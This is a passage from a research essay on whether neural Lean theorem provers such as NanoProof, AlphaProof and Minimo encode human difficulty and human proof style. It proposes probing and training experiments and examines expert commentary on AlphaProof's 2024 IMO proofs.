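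$$\frac{0.8 - 0.56 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.56^2)(1 - 0.7^2)}} \approx 0.69$$

The corresponding false result for failure rates was 0.48. The probe's is larger because the activations in this example contain hardness exactly, while failures reflect it only roughly. Also controlling for prover difficulty, which has a correlation of 0.8 with hardness, lowers the probe's false result only to 0.57.

A better control is a second probe, trained on the same activations to predict the hardness measure. Random errors in the measure tend to average out over many problems, so this probe's predictions should be closer to true hardness than the measure itself. In the example, with enough training problems, the predictions would match true hardness and the false result would disappear. Researchers can then test whether adding the human-difficulty probe to the hardness probe improves predictions of human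 difficulty on exams that neither probe has seen.

This method works less well if hardness has several components. People might struggle more with obscure lemmas while provers struggle more with long lists of cases, but both are mathematical properties. The two probes would then differ even if neither relied on information about people. Separate probes for proof length, number of cases and search effort would reduce this problem. The method also fails if errors in the hardness measure can be predicted from the statement, as when Mathlib lacks lemmas for a whole topic.

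Prover difficulty also needs a good measure. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) argues that a problem's source, such as a textbook or the IMO, is a poor guide to how hard its Lean version is for a neural prover. It instead measures difficulty by how many of four runs by other provers solved the problem. No change it tested to its main prover's prompts or sampling produced a proof of any problem that all four runs had failed, which suggests that the score captures something the provers share. But the four runs came from only two provers, each run once with 16 attempts and once with 32, and both had learned from human mathematics, so controlling for this score could hide a real effect.

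### Changing the activations

Information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. To test whether it does, researchers can add the probe's direction to the activations during search:

$$h' = h + k\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A positive $k$ raises the probe's estimate of how hard the problem is for people, and a negative $k$ lowers it. Researchers then record whether the prover explores different goals and how many search steps it needs to find a proof.

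NanoProof suits this test because it computes tactics and values in separate passes through the network. An experimenter can change only the value pass to test whether the direction affects which goals the search pursues, or only the tactic pass to test whether it affects which tactics the prover tries.

Altering the activations could change the search simply by raising the estimates of how many steps remain. NanoProof's search discounts a state's value by a factor of 0.98 per remaining step, so adding ten steps to every estimate would shrink the value term to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, of its former size. The search would then favour less-visited tactics somewhat more, even if the alteration had nothing to do with human difficulty. Researchers should therefore compare the result with a run in which they add ten steps to every estimate directly. They should also try altering the activations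 along random directions of the same size, and along the direction of the hardness probe.

Existing results with this technique are mixed. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) looks for a direction that corresponds to explaining a proof informally, and adds it to a language model's activations to improve its formal proofs. Subhnil and colleagues cite a study of two language models in which the direction of a correctness probe was useful for predicting mistakes, but moving along it did not consistently improve accuracy.

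### An experiment with NanoProof

NanoProof is the most practical prover for a first study because it is fully public and, at 1 billion parameters, needs little compute. It is too weak for IMO or Putnam problems, but its miniF2F results suggest that AMC problems would give a useful mix of successes and failures.

The 3,775 AMC problems that Lugoloobi and colleagues used already have human difficulty scores. Someone would have to translate them into Lean, check the translations by hand, and drop problems that depend on a picture. Suppose 2,000 remain, 20 from each of 100 exams. The Lean versions would probably be in Easy Mode, with the answers included, so the human scores would partly reflect the difficulty of finding answers that the prover is given.

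Many of these problems may already be among the 96,967 statements that NanoProof trained on during reinforcement learning. The value network could have learned the length of its own proofs for those problems, which would distort the comparison with new ones. The web pages that NanoProof trained on first may also contain the problems. The safest approach is to search both sources, remove any copies and retrain. According to Kripner and Straka, the initial training took 16.3 hours on four A100 graphics processors and the reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four AMD MI250 accelerators.

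Researchers would estimate how hard each problem is for the prover from repeated attempts. In their final evaluation, Kripner and Straka ran 16 attempts at each of 244 problems in 11 hours, so 2,000 problems would take about 90 hours on the same hardware. Researchers would divide the exams into five groups, train the probe on four and test it on the fifth, then rotate until every problem has a prediction from a probe that wasn't trained on its exam.

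If the errors within an exam correlate at 0.05, the 2,000 problems carry about as much information as

$$\frac{2{,}000}{1 + 19 \times 0.05} \approx 1{,}026$$

independent ones. This is enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a remaining correlation of about 0.09, so better controls would help more than a larger sample. Researchers should also follow Subhnil and colleagues in deciding beforehand how much the activations have to improve on the best alternative. An increase of 0.05 in the test correlation would be a reasonable minimum.

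The main possible results would have different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe does no better than the statement's words and length | The network adds little to what the text already reveals |
| The probe beats the text but adds nothing to the value output and hardness probes | The activations contain mathematical hardness or the prover's expected progress |
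| The probe beats every comparison, but its direction affects search no more than a random one | The network contains something related to human-specific difficulty but makes little use of it |
| The probe beats every comparison, and its direction affects search more than the controls do | The network contains something related to human-specific difficulty and uses it |

The second result seems most likely for NanoProof. Its value labels are based on proof depth, and a Lean statement leaves out most of the wording that makes a problem confusing or familiar to a student. The main reason to expect more information about human difficulty is that NanoProof was first trained on web pages about mathematics, where people may discuss which problems are hard. If the result is negative, the network could still contain information that a linear probe can't extract, although Lugoloobi and colleagues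 found that small neural networks predicted human difficulty no better than linear probes did.

Even the last result would not show where the information came from, since students and NanoProof might lack practice with the same kinds of problems. Repeating the probe on copies of the network saved after each stage of training would narrow down the source. If the probe's score is high after training on web pages and falls during proof training, the information probably came from ordinary mathematical text. If the information first appears during reinforcement learning, experience with proofs is a better explanation, though the practice problems in that stage also came from people.

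## Comparing provers trained with and without human text

Unlike a probe, a training experiment can show where a prover's information about human difficulty came from. Suppose two provers differ only in whether they learned from human material. If only the prover that learned from it shares people's difficulties or habits, the material is the likely cause. Researchers have run parts of this experiment since 2020, mostly to find out what makes provers stronger.

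### How human information reaches a prover

Human information can reach a prover by at least six routes. All of them were open in AlphaProof:

| Route | What AlphaProof received |
|---|---|
| Pre-training text | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text |
| Human proofs | 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib |
| Lemma names and library structure | Mathlib itself, available in every proof |
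| Choice of problems | About a million informal problems |
| Autoformalization | Formal statements written by a version of Gemini |
| Proposed answers | Hundreds of candidates from Gemini 1.5 Pro at the 2024 IMO |

The Mathlib proofs probably mattered more than the short fine-tuning stage suggests, because AlphaProof was still trained on them while it learned from its own searches. Fine-tuning went through the 300,000 pairs about seven times. The same pairs made up a tenth of the examples in the main reinforcement learning, which Hubert and colleagues ran for a million steps. If that share applied to batches of 4,096 examples, the network saw each human pair about 1,400 more times. During test-time training the share rose to 25 per cent, although this included some of AlphaProof's own earlier proofs.

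The library can make a proof look human even if the prover has never seen a human proof. In its solution to the 2020 IMO inequality, AlphaProof used a lemma called `Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted`. The "4" marks a version for four numbers, which matches the problem's four variables. Someone had already chosen to give this case its own lemma. The name also describes the content, which makes the lemma easier to find for a network trained on mathematics in English.

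Autoformalization adds a second source of human influence on the problems, because people wrote the originals and a model trained on human text then translated them into Lean. DeepMind checked its translations against 50 IMO and 50 Putnam problems, all from even-numbered years, so contest problems also influenced how it judged the translator.

The proposed answers came from outside the prover. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, a reader quotes the AlphaProof paper's account. Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 of the 2024 IMO required an answer as well as a proof. DeepMind used the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, with some hand-written examples and the ability to run Python, to generate hundreds of candidate answers. The correct answer was among them for all four problems. Having the correct answer to Problem 5, that the snail needs three attempts,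 wasn't enough for AlphaProof to solve it.

Any information Gemini had learned about typical olympiad answers helped AlphaProof's score, but that information may not be in AlphaProof's own network, so a probe of the network could miss it completely. Researchers can remove this influence without retraining anything by giving the correct answer to every prover or to none.

### Switching the routes on and off

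A practical experiment would vary three things: text pre-training, human proofs and human-chosen practice problems. Each would be either present or absent, which makes eight provers. All eight would have the same architecture, training budget, library and test problems.

If $Y_{tpc}$ is a prover's resemblance to people by some measure, with each subscript equal to 1 when that kind of human material is present, the average effect of text is

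$$\Delta_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{p,c}\left(Y_{1pc} - Y_{0pc}\right)$$

where $p$ stands for human proofs and $c$ for human-chosen problems. The four differences should also appear separately. Text might raise resemblance by 0.20 in provers that have no human proofs and by 0.02 in provers that do, and the average of 0.11 would describe neither.

Removing human text from a prover's training data also removes a lot of training, so the two provers would differ in how much they were trained as well as in what they were trained on. A fairer control would replace the human text with the same number of tokens of machine-generated formal material. It also has to exclude code, since people wrote most of it and put explanations in the comments.

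Lample and colleagues point out that without human proofs to train on, a randomly initialized network would never produce a valid tactic, so it would have no successes to learn from. One solution is to have the proof environment list the legal moves, so that the network only has to choose among them. Another is to start with computer-generated proofs. Lample and colleagues did something similar as a supplement, converting theorems from a random generator into Lean training data.

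Replacing the practice problems requires a generator that doesn't reproduce human preferences. A language model asked to invent theorems would reintroduce those preferences. Randomly generated statements avoid this, but most are trivial or false.

All eight provers would still use Mathlib, so an extra check should retrain them with its lemma names replaced by neutral ones such as `lemma_18274`. If text pre-training helps much less after the change, part of its benefit came from helping the provers understand the names. Retraining is necessary because a network that learned the old names would do badly with new ones simply because they were unfamiliar.

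The experiment is feasible at NanoProof's scale. Training each version three times would take 24 runs, which by Kripner and Straka's estimates would together use less than a quarter of the computation used to train HyperTree Proof Search once. The repeats matter because the unit of comparison is the training run. Testing one run on thousands of problems measures that run precisely but gives little evidence of whether another run with the same data would behave the same way. With three runs per version, each average effect compares 12 runs with 12 others, and its standard error is about 0.4 times the standard deviation between runs.

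### What to measure, and why strength gets in the way

Researchers need overall success rates to match the provers in ability, but these rates don't measure how closely a prover resembles human mathematicians. To measure resemblance, researchers could use the correlation between prover difficulty and human difficulty after controlling for hardness, the accuracy of a probe, and the prover's choice between proofs that are about equally easy to find. The prover's choice of proof is the most direct test of whether it has learned human habits.

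All of these can change when a prover simply gets better. Suppose a prover's difficulty correlates 0.5 with human difficulty, both follow a normal distribution, and researchers record only whether it solves each problem. The correlation between failure and human difficulty would be:

| Problems solved | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.29 |
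| 99% | 0.13 |

A prover appears to become more human as its success rate rises from 1 to 50 per cent, and less human as it rises from 50 to 99 per cent, even though the underlying relationship stays the same.

Agreement with human proofs has a similar problem, because it depends on a prover's strength as well as its preferences. In a hypothetical set of proof states, only one lemma works in 60 per cent, while in the rest two work equally well and people always use the same one. A strong prover that finds a working lemma 90 per cent of the time, with no preference between the two, will match the human choice in 72 per cent of states. A weak prover that finds one only half the time, but picks the human favourite in 90 per cent of those cases when two lemmas work, will match in 48 per cent. Restricting the comparison to states where the prover chose one of two working lemmas ranks them correctly,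 with the weak prover at 90 per cent and the strong one at 50.

A stronger prover can also resemble people less. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, used their prover, GPT-f, to find shorter versions of existing library proofs, and 23 of them were accepted into the library. These proofs necessarily differ from the ones people had written, so a weaker prover that couldn't find them would have looked more human.

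Researchers can match provers on success by giving the weaker one more search at test time or by using an earlier checkpoint of the stronger one. More search may hide a network's tendencies, because the prover tries more options before settling on a proof. Using an earlier checkpoint means the two provers have had different amounts of training. I would trust a difference more if it appeared under both methods and in the original comparison at equal compute.

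The matching should use a separate set of problems, and it should hold within each subject. Two provers that each solve half the problems aren't well matched if one solves the algebra and the other solves the combinatorics.

A matched prover trained without human data would also help researchers account for imperfect controls for hardness. In the earlier example, a prover with no information about people still had a partial correlation of 0.48 with human difficulty. If the matched prover also has a partial correlation of 0.48, that is the size of the false effect, and researchers can check whether the prover trained on human text exceeds it.

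This comparison works only if hardness affects both provers equally. Suppose the prover trained without human data is less consistent, so its difficulty correlates 0.6 with true hardness instead of 0.8. Its partial correlation then falls to 0.33. The other prover's is 0.15 higher, which would look like human resemblance even if neither prover models human difficulty. This can happen even when the provers have equal success rates, so researchers should also check that repeated runs agree equally well for both.

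### What text pre-training did for GPT-f

Polu and Sutskever ran an early test of pretraining on text. Their prover, GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a proof system in which every step substitutes expressions into an axiom or an earlier theorem. Some versions started from random weights, while others first trained on 260 billion tokens of general web text. Some of the latter then trained on another 16 billion tokens of either code or a mixture called WebMath. The table shows the percentage of about 1,000 held-out library theorems that each version proved.

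| Pre-training | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96 | 31.58 |
| Web text | 32.34 | 39.61 |
| Web text, then code | 33.61 | 41.55 |
| Web text, then WebMath | 34.79 | 42.56 |

Pre-training helped the larger model more than the smaller one. General web text accounts for 8 points of the larger model's 11-percentage-point gain. WebMath did slightly better than code, which Polu and Sutskever take as a hint that the model transferred more than syntax. But the gap is only about one point at either size, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so confirming the difference would take repeated runs.

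"None" means only that a model had no pre-training on text. Every version still trained on the human proofs in Metamath's library, so the experiment removed only one source of human influence. The pre-trained versions also used more compute. The larger model trained on about 290 billion tokens with pre-training and about 18 billion without it, so some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind.

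The paper mostly reports success at proving theorems, but one of its measures is closer to resemblance to human proofs. This measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. The larger model's perplexity fell from 1.040 to 1.024, apparently on held-out human proofs. For a step 100 tokens long, this would raise the typical probability of reproducing the human step exactly from about 2 per cent to about 9 per cent.

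That is a large change, but it isn't clear evidence of a human habit. Once a model has chosen which theorem to apply in Metamath, the goal determines much of what it has to write, and a more accurate model will make fewer mistakes copying it. Success and prediction also improved together, which is the problem that matching is meant to solve.

Polu and Sutskever suggested probing their pre-trained models for whether formal statements are true. Researchers could also probe these models for human difficulty and see whether the probe works better on the one trained on WebMath than on the one trained on code. WebMath would suit this test because a third of it came from Math StackExchange, where people ask about mathematics they are stuck on.

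### Replacing human proofs with generated ones

Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, trained a Metamath prover called Holophrasm on different shares of 21,786 human proofs, sometimes adding proofs from their own generator, MetaGen. They also measured how often the prover's lemma-selection network ranked the lemma used in the human proof first. Of the measures in these studies, this comes closest to a direct test of resemblance to human proofs.

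| Human proofs | Generated proofs added | Human lemma ranked first (%) | Test theorems proved, out of 2,720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 | 219 |
| None | 300,000, rewarded for human-looking statements | 25.1 | 357 |
| 10% | None | 41.2 | 454 |
| 10% | 1 million, from an untrained generator | 45.4 | 457 |
| 10% | 1 million, from a generator trained on human proofs | 46.1 | 472 |
| 20% | None | 47.0 | 476 |
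| 100% | None | 51.5 | 557 |

Agreement with people and the number of theorems proved mostly rise together, so the table as a whole can't separate them. But some rows are close to a matched comparison. Adding a million proofs from the untrained generator barely changed the number of theorems proved, from 454 to 457, but raised agreement with the human lemma by about 4 points.

The machine-made proofs probably made the prover more human-like because their generator, though it had no trained network, still picked theorems according to how often existing human proofs used them. The extra proofs may also have improved the lemma rankings in ways that didn't help complete a proof.

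The prover trained on 10 per cent of the human proofs, plus proofs from a trained generator, almost matches the one trained on 20 per cent on both measures. Generated proofs can therefore replace some human ones without much loss of resemblance. But this generator had learned to imitate human proofs, so the prover still received information from them indirectly.

Human theorems influenced even the second row. MetaGen saw no human proofs there, but it was rewarded for producing theorems that a classifier couldn't distinguish from human ones. An untrained measure of word overlap ranked the human lemma first 14.3 per cent of the time. Much of the 25.1 per cent may therefore reflect only the lemma's resemblance to the goal.

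The results also show why human proofs have to be removed completely, since a few leaked ones could teach a prover a human method. The first tenth of the human proofs produced about 70 per cent of the gain in theorems proved and 80 per cent of the gain in agreement. GPT-f was even more sensitive to small amounts of data on one narrow task, nine-digit addition. Adding 100 generated proofs of such sums, along with a few hundred proofs of other kinds, raised the larger model's success on new ones from 12 to 76 per cent.

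Lample and colleagues show that a prover can begin training without human proofs, at least in a simple setting. They built an environment called Equations, where proving means rearranging formulas using basic rules, and generated all the initial training proofs at random. The prover then practised on identities from mathematics books. It proved 91.3 per cent of them at least once during training, including one that took 117 steps. A version that stopped learning after the random proofs never proved more than 36 per cent. Practising on human-chosen problems therefore helped a lot even without human solutions, although practising on any problems of similar difficulty might have helped as much. Lample and colleagues measured success in Equations and didn't compare the proofs with human ones.

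### Minimo starts from axioms

Minimo uses none of the three kinds of human material. Poesia and colleagues gave it a randomly initialized network with about 8.5 million parameters, roughly a hundredth the size of NanoProof's, and the axioms of one subject at a time. The subjects were propositional logic, arithmetic and groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Minimo's training alternated between inventing statements and trying to prove them. A randomly initialized network can't write a meaningful statement, so the system let it choose only symbols that could continue a well-formed statement. The environment also listed the possible proof steps, which prevented invalid tactics. In each of five rounds, Minimo produced 200 conjectures and spent up to 1,000 search steps on each.

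Most early conjectures were false or too hard, so Poesia and colleagues also used the failed proof attempts. If Minimo tried to prove 2 + 1 = 0 and instead derived 2 + 1 = 3, the system stored that result as a theorem, with its proof. It then rated each theorem by how unlikely the current network was to produce its proof, labelled the tenth with the least likely proofs "hard", and trained the network to produce more theorems like them. Without the theorems from failed attempts, Minimo increasingly produced easy conjectures, often ones that concluded 0 = 0.

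The proofs of its own conjectures got longer over training:

| Subject | Average steps, early and late | Longest proof, early and late |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2.67, 5.00 | 4, 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75, 4.21 | 5, 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36, 3.35 | 4, 7 |

It also solved more human-written problems from Stephen Kleene's logic textbook and the Natural Number Game, although it had never practised on them. After the final round, it proved four of Kleene's theorems that it had not proved before, including the rule that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C.

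This shows that a prover can learn something useful for human mathematics with almost no human examples. It doesn't show whether Minimo's proofs resemble human ones, because Poesia and colleagues measured success and compared only one proof with a human version. Three of the 12 steps in the main case of that proof only establish that an expression equals itself. A weak prover leaves such steps in its proofs whatever it learned from. Researchers should therefore prune every proof with the same routine, such as NanoProof's, before comparing it with human work.

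### NanoProof and other recent systems

Provers described as trained "from scratch" or by "self-play" have often learned a great deal from people. NanoProof (2026) started from random weights but trained on all three kinds of human material. Kripner and Straka describe DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) as using recursive self-play, but it began as a language model with 671 billion parameters. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry did train on synthetic problems and proofs, but it covers only geometry.

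Other provers were trained on human-written problems but without human proofs. Poesia and colleagues cite two earlier examples, TacticZero and rlCoP, which both used reinforcement learning. People also chose which features of a proof state rlCoP could use.

Kripner and Straka tried training NanoProof on 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub, after the web text and before Mathlib. They saw no improvement and left this step out of the final version. This suggests that a little more human code didn't help, but it doesn't show what removing the existing human material would do. The only component they properly tested by removal was a method for making the proposed tactics more varied, which added 2 percentage points with a small search budget. They measured how many problems NanoProof solved, not how closely it resembled people.

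NanoProof is still the obvious choice for the eight-way comparison. The main risk is that versions trained without human proofs would solve too few Lean problems to match with the others. It would make sense to start with easier test problems and the two provers that differ only in text pre-training.

### What remains human in a prover trained from axioms

People still chose Minimo's axioms, and the choice affects which theorems are hard. Its arithmetic defines addition by the rules n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. The hardest game level Minimo solved was (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which needs a proof by induction. If people had defined addition by recursion on the first number instead of the second, that level would have been an axiom.

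Players of the Natural Number Game use the same definition as Minimo. If they also struggled with that level, the shared difficulty would come from the axioms, not from anything Minimo had learned about players.

The axiom files also contain labels that set whether the search uses a rule to derive new facts or to work backwards from the goal. Induction, for example, is labelled for working backwards. A person who understood how to use induction supplied that information, so Minimo didn't have to learn it.

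The notation people chose also subtly limited which ideas Minimo could express, because it couldn't write conjectures longer than 150 tokens. A concept may never appear if it has no symbol of its own and needs a long definition.

People also selected the test problems. Poesia and colleagues kept only game levels that don't depend on earlier lemmas. The results therefore cover a small set of statements that people found worth teaching and that have short proofs from the axioms. Adding randomly generated theorems to the test would show whether the same pattern holds for statements that people didn't select.

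Researchers could run a small test of human influence by reversing the definition of addition, so that it recurses on the other argument. Two provers, one trained on human text and one trained without it, would both practise under the new definition. For a prover with no bias toward the usual definition, the easy and hard versions of a theorem about addition should swap. If the text-trained prover keeps trying induction on the variable that worked under the usual definition, it has probably carried over a human convention.

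## How experts read AlphaProof's 2024 olympiad proofs

People outside DeepMind can read AlphaProof's proofs, but they can't retrain it or probe its network. In July 2024, DeepMind published AlphaProof's Lean solutions to Problems 1, 2 and 6 of that year's IMO (P1, P2 and P6 below). Experienced Lean users began discussing them the same day in the forum thread Wieser had started.

The experts' remarks are informal first impressions. Floris van Doorn, a Mathlib contributor who made some of the sharpest criticisms, said he had read only the first few lines of the proofs. The experts all knew that a machine had written them. Lean experts working with DeepMind had also added English explanations to the files because the proofs were hard to follow without them, and these explanations could make a proof look more human than it was.

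Google DeepMind had already asked Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, to grade the solutions under the IMO's marking rules. Each of the three solutions earned all seven points, which means the arguments were complete and correct, but not necessarily natural. Van Doorn thought a contestant who wrote P2 the way AlphaProof did would probably get full marks too.

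A proof can differ from human practice in its syntax and choice of tactics, in the order of its steps, or in its central idea. All three proofs have strange syntax and tactics, but only the P6 proof has a clearly unusual central idea.

### P1: forcing each term in turn

The task in P1 is to find every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is divisible by n for every positive integer n. Here ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers.

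A standard solution writes α as a whole number k plus a fraction ε. If k is even, its contribution to the sum is divisible by n, so ⌊ε⌋ + ⌊2ε⌋ + … + ⌊nε⌋ must be too. If the earlier terms are all zero, then ⌊nε⌋ is a multiple of n but smaller than n, so it is also zero. Since this holds for every n, ε is smaller than every 1/n and must be zero. If k is odd, the same method shows that ⌊nε⌋ equals n − 1 for every n, which is impossible for a fraction below 1.

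AlphaProof avoided splitting the problem into these two cases. The condition for n = 2 means that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ = 2l for some integer l. AlphaProof's proof relies on the formula

$$\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor = \lfloor \alpha \rfloor + 2n\,(l - \lfloor \alpha \rfloor)$$

If this formula holds for every n, the rounded multiples of α grow by exactly 2(l − ⌊α⌋) at each step, so α must equal that even integer. The formula follows by induction, because the earlier terms leave only two possible values for the next term, and divisibility rules out one of them.

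The central idea, using divisibility to force each term in turn, is the same as in the standard solution. A good contestant could have written AlphaProof's version. The order is less usual, because the proof first shows that the formula would be enough and only then proves the formula. The surface is much stranger. One early line reads:

```lean
useλy . x=>y.rec λS p=>?_
```

This names several variables and takes apart a hypothesis. Van Doorn had no idea what it was doing and asked what the dot meant.

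### P2: an induction on the number 12

The task in P2 is to find all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all sufficiently large n. The only such pair is (1, 1).

The trick is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1. This number shares no factor with a or b, so there are arbitrarily large n for which aⁿ⁺¹ and bⁿ⁺¹ both leave a remainder of 1. For such an n, ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, so it divides their greatest common divisor. If that divisor has stopped changing, ab + 1 must also divide the next pair, aⁿ⁺¹ + b and bⁿ⁺¹ + a. These have the same remainders as 1 + b and 1 + a, so ab + 1 divides both 1 + b and 1 + a, which is possible only if a and b are both 1.

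For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, then ab + 1 = 7. With n = 5, the two numbers are 35 and 245, which are both multiples of 7. With n = 6, they are 67 and 731, whose greatest common divisor is 1. The remainders on division by 7 repeat every six steps, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

AlphaProof used ab + 1 in essentially this way. But it first proved that a = b = 1 would follow if ab + 1 divided the eventual common divisor, and only then proved that it does. A person would usually prove the divisibility first.

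The proof's best-known oddity is its opening step, an induction on the number 12, written as `(10)+2`. Induction normally proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for 0 (the base case) and then showing that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1. When a Lean user asks for induction on a particular number, Lean replaces that number with a variable wherever it appears in the goal. The number 12 doesn't appear in P2, so the replacement changes nothing. The base case is the original problem, and the other case is to prove the theorem while assuming it is true.

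The induction is valid but unnecessary, because AlphaProof solved the entire problem inside the base case. It closed the inductive step with `congr 26`, a command that matches the parts of two expressions down to 26 levels, although `assumption` would have been the obvious choice.

### P6: a familiar example and an unusual bound

P6 is about functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of two equations must hold:

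$$f(x+f(y)) = f(x)+y \quad\text{or}\quad f(f(x)+y) = x+f(y)$$

The problem is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any such function. The answer is two. Solving it requires an example with two values and a proof that no such function gives more than two.

One example is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, for which f(1) + f(−1) = 0 and f(½) + f(−½) = −2. AlphaProof used a function of this kind. Gowers called one of AlphaProof's constructions "non-obvious" and said it was well beyond what he had thought possible. He was probably referring to this function, though DeepMind's announcement doesn't identify the construction.

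To prove the upper bound, people usually begin by proving general properties of f. Setting y = x makes the two equations identical, so f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x) for every x. If f(a) and f(b) both equal t, then f leaves a + t and b + t unchanged. Applying the original condition to a and b then gives a + t = b + t, so a = b, and f never takes the same value twice. Similar substitutions show that f(0) = 0 and that f takes every rational value. A longer argument shows that f(r) + f(−r) has at most one value other than zero.

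AlphaProof's proof of the bound repeatedly substitutes particular values into the condition and splits into cases according to which equation holds, instead of developing general properties in this way. Five splits can produce up to 32 cases, although many end quickly. This suits a search that treats each case as a separate goal, but a person would find the cases very tedious to track.

The proof's notation is also odd. At one point it contains `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))`, which means `u (-a)`. Van Doorn pointed out that the extra symbols do nothing.

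| Problem | Surface | Order of steps | Central idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Strange | Uses the main formula before proving it | Close to the standard solution |
| P2 | Strange, with a pointless induction | Draws the conclusion before proving the key fact | Same as the standard solution |
| P6 | Strange | Works through a long series of cases | Familiar example, unusual proof of the bound |

### Did self-play produce the strange style?

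Kim Morrison, another Mathlib contributor, thought the odd syntax made AlphaProof look more like AlphaZero playing against Lean than like Gemini reading human proofs. Morrison was excited that this worked but worried that future AI systems and mathematicians might not understand each other.

The training data partly support Morrison's inference. During its main reinforcement learning, AlphaProof trained mostly on examples from its own attempts. Hubert and colleagues report that it stored up to 60 million state–tactic pairs from these attempts, 200 times as many as it had from Mathlib. But it kept training on the Mathlib pairs throughout, and an unusual style doesn't show that it had lost what it learned from people.

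AlphaProof included a pointless induction in P2, and it also took an unnecessary step in a 2016 Putnam proof that Hubert and colleagues print. It split the proof into two cases, depending on whether any real numbers exist, and dealt with the case where none do before moving on to the integral it had to calculate.

Several features of the search could produce text like this, even around a familiar mathematical idea.

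**Working backwards.** Jireh Loreaux, also a Mathlib contributor, noticed that AlphaProof repeatedly uses `suffices`, a command that replaces the current goal with a statement that would be enough to prove it. He suggested that this also gives Lean more information for filling in details. Kevin Lacker, another reader, had a simpler explanation. If the search finds a proof by working back from E to A, it may leave the tactics in the order it found them, whereas a person would rearrange the argument to run from A to E.

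This fits P1 and P2 but doesn't describe AlphaProof's style in general. Only one of the six other proofs that Hubert and colleagues print uses `suffices`, although it does so four times. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, also observed that the IMO proofs often argue forwards.

Lacker compared the pointless steps in AlphaProof's proofs to AlphaGo's habit of making idle moves when it was already winning. An unnecessary step doesn't make a proof invalid, so a system that gets little reward for brevity might leave such steps in.

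Later descriptions show that AlphaProof's reward favoured short proofs. *Alphaproof and the IMO*, by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, shows a reward of −1 for a step in the proof tree. Kripner and Straka, who modelled NanoProof's search on AlphaProof's, penalize the depth of the whole tree. But the effect was weak. With AlphaProof's discount of 0.99, a wasted step lowers the first term of the search score by only 1 per cent. The scheduler also rarely returned to problems that AlphaProof could already prove reliably, which left few chances to find shorter proofs of them.

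NanoProof shows that a penalty for length isn't enough to prevent wasted steps. In one representative run, Kripner and Straka's pruning routine shortened 59 per cent of the proofs with more than one tactic. Separately, 18 per cent of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the path. NanoProof rejects these loops during the search, so it would have rejected P2's induction on 12. Its pruning routine would also have removed the induction, since the proof of the base case also proves the original theorem.

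The penalty may even have made individual lines harder to read, because it counts tactics rather than characters and so favours doing more in each tactic. Loreaux was impressed by AlphaProof's complicated calls to `nlinarith`, the automatic solver for nonlinear inequalities. Some of these calls contained smaller proofs of the facts they used, where a person might have put each fact on its own line.

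AlphaProof generated its tactics as text by random sampling, which can produce redundant brackets and symbols. These don't make a tactic fail in Lean, so nothing removed them. If a proof succeeded, AlphaProof trained on it with the redundant symbols included, and could learn to produce them more often. This would explain the odd syntax without implying anything about how the system found its mathematical ideas.

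Myers suggested that the useless steps might give the network more time to "think", since language models sometimes perform better when they can write extra words first. This is unlikely to explain the induction on 12. The network chooses each tactic after reading the current goal, and the induction's base case has the same goal as before, so the induction passes no intermediate reasoning forward. It does add another point where the network can sample tactics, which might help. Myers's idea is a more plausible explanation for unnecessary symbols inside a tactic, because the network does more computation as it writes each one. Researchers could test this by checking whether unnecessary symbols are more common in tactics that are difficult for the network to choose.

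Researchers could test Morrison's inference directly by giving the same goals to copies of NanoProof saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. If odd syntax appears only after the prover begins learning from its own proofs, self-play is probably the cause.

Even then, the result would explain only the style. AlphaProof's use of ab + 1 doesn't show that it learned human habits, since the human-written Lean solution *IMO 2024 N4 (P2)* notes that every solution its author knew of used the same number. The bound in P6 is better evidence of an unusual approach, but it comes from a single proof of a problem that almost no contestant solved.

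### Why the 2025 proofs were easier to read

Lean users reacted differently to the next year's proofs. Meiburg (2025), in *Harmonic*, started a forum discussion of Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 IMO. Myers said the long 2025 proofs felt "a lot more readable" than AlphaProof's.

Justin Asher, another forum user, reported that Aristotle's solution to the 2025 P1 was much longer than AlphaProof's solution to the 2024 P1, at 96,000 characters compared with 6,400. These are different problems, so the 15-to-1 ratio is weak evidence of the provers' relative efficiency. However, the longest human-written IMO solution Asher found in a public collection had 47,000 characters, about half the length of Aristotle's.

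The 2025 proofs may be easier to follow because they contain many `have` statements, each stating an intermediate result before proving it. Asher thought some other provers overused these statements because they imitated ordinary mathematical writing. Myers thought `have` statements could provide useful structure, although Mathlib's contributors usually prefer separate lemmas with short proofs.

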